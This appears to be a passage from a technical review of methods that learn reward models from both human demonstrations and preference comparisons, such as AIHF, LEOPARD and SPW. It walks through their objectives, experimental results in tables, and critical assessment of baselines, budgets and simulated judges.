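For language models, Li and colleagues propose an algorithm called AIHF, short for Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback. Each round first improves the policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning. It then moves the reward's parameters a small step along the combined gradient described earlier, which for a demonstration d, an answer a drawn from the policy and one preference pair is

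∇r(d) − ∇r(a) + λ σ(r(l) − r(w)) (∇r(w) − ∇r(l)).

Because the reward is updated before the policy is fully trained, each step follows the gradient of L(θ) only approximately. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the average squared gradient still shrinks like 1/√K over K rounds. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where the gradient is zero, but for a neural network that point need not be the best fit.

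The smaller experiments trained Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 demonstrations. The scores come from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model and are averaged over three runs.

| Method | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
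| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Usual three-stage pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuning loss plus DPO | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of pairs lowered the pipeline's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02, which is consistent with the demonstrations making up for the missing preferences. These demonstrations were the preferred answers from 10,000 of Anthropic's pairs. A language model had written them, and people had judged each one better than a single alternative. The experiment therefore tests a way of using data more than it tests the value of human-written examples.

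A second experiment used an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and over three times as many demonstrations as preference pairs. The usual reinforcement learning method did not fit on the available hardware, so the policy instead generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair.

The average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.5 for the starting model to 63.2 with DPO and 64.8 with AIHF. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Adding a fine-tuning loss to DPO gave 64.3, so AIHF's separate reward model, which requires extra computation, added half a point.

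Li and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Both (AIHF) | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The joint reward's gain is almost entirely in reasoning, and it did slightly worse on both chat categories. One possible reason is that the preference data contained few comparisons relevant to reasoning, but the experiment can't confirm this.

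The design of the tests on simulated robots favoured AIHF, because the preference pairs came from poor and middling policies and the demonstrations from good ones. For a running robot, the average true reward was 7,226 for the losing trajectories, 9,434 for the winning ones and 11,635 for the demonstrations. A reward fitted to the pairs alone therefore had to extrapolate to behaviour better than any in its training data. The pipeline started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations and failed to improve on it, while AIHF started from a random policy and ended up performing better. Real data may well look like this when experts demonstrate and annotators compare a weak model's outputs. We can't tell from this result whether AIHF would still do better if the compared trajectories were as good as the demonstrations.

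### Demonstrations as rankings

LEOPARD, the 2025 method of Brown and colleagues, treats every piece of feedback as a *partial ordering*, a ranking that may leave some items uncompared. Each item is a softmax choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it:

P(i) = exp(β r(i)) / (exp(β r(i)) + Σ exp(β r(k))), summing over every k ranked below i.

The likelihood multiplies these probabilities together. For a preference pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Successful demonstrations rank above the agent's own behaviour, which ranks above any failed demonstrations. The person can also rank the demonstrations against each other.

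In the toy example with θ = (2,1), suppose A and B are demonstrations and the agent has produced C. If nobody has ranked A against B, each demonstration is compared only with C, and the likelihood is 0.88 × 0.73, or 0.64. If someone ranks A above B, A is compared with both B and C, and the likelihood becomes 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49, as in the Plackett–Luce model.

Brown and colleagues explain why a simpler objective fails. It treats the demonstrations as one group and maximises the probability that the choice falls somewhere in that group. If two demonstrations have rewards of 3 and −3 and the agent's behaviour has a reward of 0, that probability is 0.95, even though one demonstration ranks well below the agent's behaviour. LEOPARD gives the same rewards a likelihood of only 0.05. The simpler objective's gradient also raises the reward of whichever demonstration already has the higher one, so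 it reinforces arbitrary differences in the initial rewards.

LEOPARD keeps agent trajectories in the comparison set for the rest of training and always ranks them below the demonstrations. If the agent comes to perform as well as the demonstrator, its good trajectories become false negatives.

Training repeats three steps eight times. It collects preferences on the agent's recent behaviour, fits the reward to all the data, and trains the policy. Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with two baselines on four simulated tasks, using 16 random seeds per condition. One baseline is AILP. The other is the usual sequence, which fits a neural network reward to demonstrations by MaxEnt (a method called DeepIRL) and then fine-tunes it on preferences. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training. For each baseline, it shows the best result from several training lengths.

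| Task | LEOPARD, both | AILP, both | AILP, demonstrations only | DeepIRL, then preferences | DeepIRL, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | −45 | 1,540 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 554 | 1 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −100 | −1,720 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | 555 | −766 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD beats every other method that uses both kinds of data, by wide margins, but the baselines look suspiciously weak. DeepIRL did better without its preference stage on all four tasks, and AILP did better without preferences on three. The demonstration-only runs had twice as many demonstrations, but that alone is unlikely to explain the increase on Ant from −766 to 1,780. Either preference fine-tuning destroyed most of what the reward had learned, which Brown and colleagues warn can happen, or the baselines were poorly tuned for mixed data.

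The comparison has other weaknesses. Only LEOPARD could use the rankings of the demonstrations. The AILP baseline lacked AILP's initial exploration and its rule for choosing questions. On Cliff Walking, Brown and colleagues removed runs with extremely low rewards. They removed two of LEOPARD's 16 runs and as many as seven of 16 for one setting of the sequential baseline. These exclusions do not affect LEOPARD's lead on the other tasks.

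### Demonstrations as weights on the steps of a clip

When a model scores a clip by summing its rewards, a preference gives every step in the clip the same push. The likelihood cannot tell the moment the robot grasps the handle from the seconds it spends drifting towards it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards fitted this way were nearly flat within each clip. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), uses demonstrations to single out the steps that matter:

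1. For each step t of a clip, find the most similar step in the expert demonstrations and measure the distance d_t to it.
2. Give the step the weight w_t = exp(−d_t/T) / Σ exp(−d_s/T), summing over all steps s of the clip, where T is a temperature.
3. Score the clip by Σ w_t r(s_t,a_t) and fit the reward with Bradley–Terry.
4. Train the policy on stored data, with no further interaction.

With T = 1 and distances of 0, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the gradient on the first step's reward is about 20 times the gradient on the last step's. SPW has no MaxEnt term, no candidate set for the demonstrations and no λ. It uses the demonstration to weight the steps of a clip in the preference likelihood, not as direct evidence of which behaviour is good.

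Gao and colleagues used eight manipulation tasks, one expert demonstration and 100 or 200 labels from the true reward. The table shows success rates averaged over the seven tasks with complete figures, each run with five seeds.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 47% | 44% |
| Imitate first, then preferences | 43% | 44% |
| Pretrain the reward on the demonstration, then preferences | 21% | 25% |
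| Add artificial pairs with the expert as winner | 54% | 48% |
| SPW | 64% | 69% |

Imitating the one demonstration without preferences succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Neither sequential method improved on preferences alone, and pretraining the reward did much worse. One demonstration is very little to pretrain on, so these results do not contradict the Atari results, where imitation mainly helped with exploration and the agent could keep practising.

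The artificial pairs helped when there were 100 labels, but helped less when there were 200. Gao and colleagues suspect that these pairs conflict with the real preferences, as the density-ratio result would predict. However, the preference-only method also did slightly worse with 200 labels than with 100, so part of the drop may be noise.

Experienced annotators also provided 200 labels on two of the tasks. SPW succeeded 56 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 2 and 40 per cent for the artificial pairs and 19 and 39 per cent for a preference-only method based on a transformer. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two tasks. The weighting could also fail if a judge rejects a clip because the robot knocks something over, since that step looks nothing like the expert's behaviour and so gets almost no weight.

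### Is a mixture better than more of one kind?

Most of these comparisons add demonstrations to a fixed number of preferences, so the combined method has more data. The Atari agents, AILP and SPW have this advantage over their preference-only baselines. An engineer with a limited budget needs to know whether an hour spent on demonstrations helps more than another hour of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues come closest to answering this, estimating that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance.

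Brown and colleagues tried to hold the feedback budget constant. They first found an amount of each kind of feedback with which LEOPARD performed moderately well, then used half of each amount in the mixture.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
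| Preferences and successes | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Successes and failures | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

The half-and-half mixture did better than demonstrations alone on two tasks and worse on the other two, with every difference within two standard errors. It did far better than preferences alone on Cliff Walking, probably better on Ant, and about the same on the other two. A mixture thus seems to perform about as well as the better of its two data sources. That is useful when nobody knows in advance which source will be better, but it is a much weaker result than the comparison with other methods suggests.

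Replacing half of the successful demonstrations with failures cut the reward sharply on Half Cheetah and Ant. The same change may have helped on Cliff Walking, where a single mistake loses 100 points and a failure shows exactly what to avoid.

The "equal" budget is equal only as measured by LEOPARD's own performance, not by human effort, and the two amounts were not equally useful on Cliff Walking, where preferences alone failed. AILP's results on the window task suggest that whether combining the two helps depends on how much data there already is. The first demonstration helped a great deal when preferences were scarce and not at all when they were plentiful.

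### Judges who share the demonstrator's reward

In the main tests of AILP, LEOPARD and SPW, and in most of the Atari runs, the judge was a program that computed the true reward of each clip. The demonstrations usually came from a policy trained on the same reward. Brown and colleagues went furthest and drew each label with probability σ(reward difference), so the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, with β = 1. (Cliff Walking is a partial exception, because its judge used a modified reward that gave credit for getting closer to the goal.)

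Such experiments remove the main danger of combining the two sources, which is that they may conflict. When the same reward generates both data sets, extra data of either kind should help on average, so an experiment can only test how well an algorithm uses it. A simulated judge and a competent simulated demonstrator with the same reward could not produce the earlier example, in which people demonstrate C more often than B but prefer B to C.

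Some experiments used data from real people, but none collected demonstrations and preferences independently from the same people. In the Atari study, contractors judged some of the clips, but different people gave the demonstrations. Anthropic's data contain human judgements, but Li and colleagues took their demonstrations from the winners of those same judgements, so the two sources agree almost by construction. In SPW's human test, a trained policy supplied the demonstration.

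Only the participants in Palan and colleagues' study both gave demonstrations and judged the resulting robots. They preferred the robot trained on both demonstrations and preferences to the one trained only on demonstrations. This could be because they steered the robot clumsily when demonstrating, or because what people do really differs from what they want. Palan and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

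### Varying the weight or the comparison set alone

Two of the systems were tested by changing only the weight between the losses. Taranovic and colleagues tried α = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. At 0.1, AILP behaved much as it did without preferences, and at 100 much as it did without demonstrations. The weight therefore matters across this thousandfold range, even though the judge and demonstrator agree. These values don't translate into values of λ because α multiplies a hinge loss.

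Li and colleagues varied the weight on the simpler objective that adds a fine-tuning loss to DPO.

| λ | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.8% |
| 10,000 | 64.3% |
| Infinite (DPO only) | 63.2% |

They conclude that the improvement over the baseline is robust to the choice of weight. But the score oddly rises as the demonstrations matter less, then falls by 1.1 points when they are removed. If τ was 0.1, each pair starts with 500 times the coefficient of a demonstration at λ = 10,000, so that run should have been almost identical to plain DPO. Yet the gap between that run and plain DPO is larger than the differences among the three joint runs. Noise or some other difference in training is a more likely cause than the demonstrations, which also casts doubt on how much the demonstrations contributed to the simpler objective's lead over DPO.

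None of the experiments with a preference term changes only the candidates that a demonstration is compared with. The automatic labels in the Atari study come closest, but they add as many as 1,000 extra pairs as well as a new kind of negative. LEOPARD and AILP differ in their comparison sets, but also in their losses, stopping rules and use of rankings. Of the 2026 systems, MAVRL has no λ to vary. The PARED experiments isolated the effect of fresh negatives, but PARED learned from demonstrations alone.
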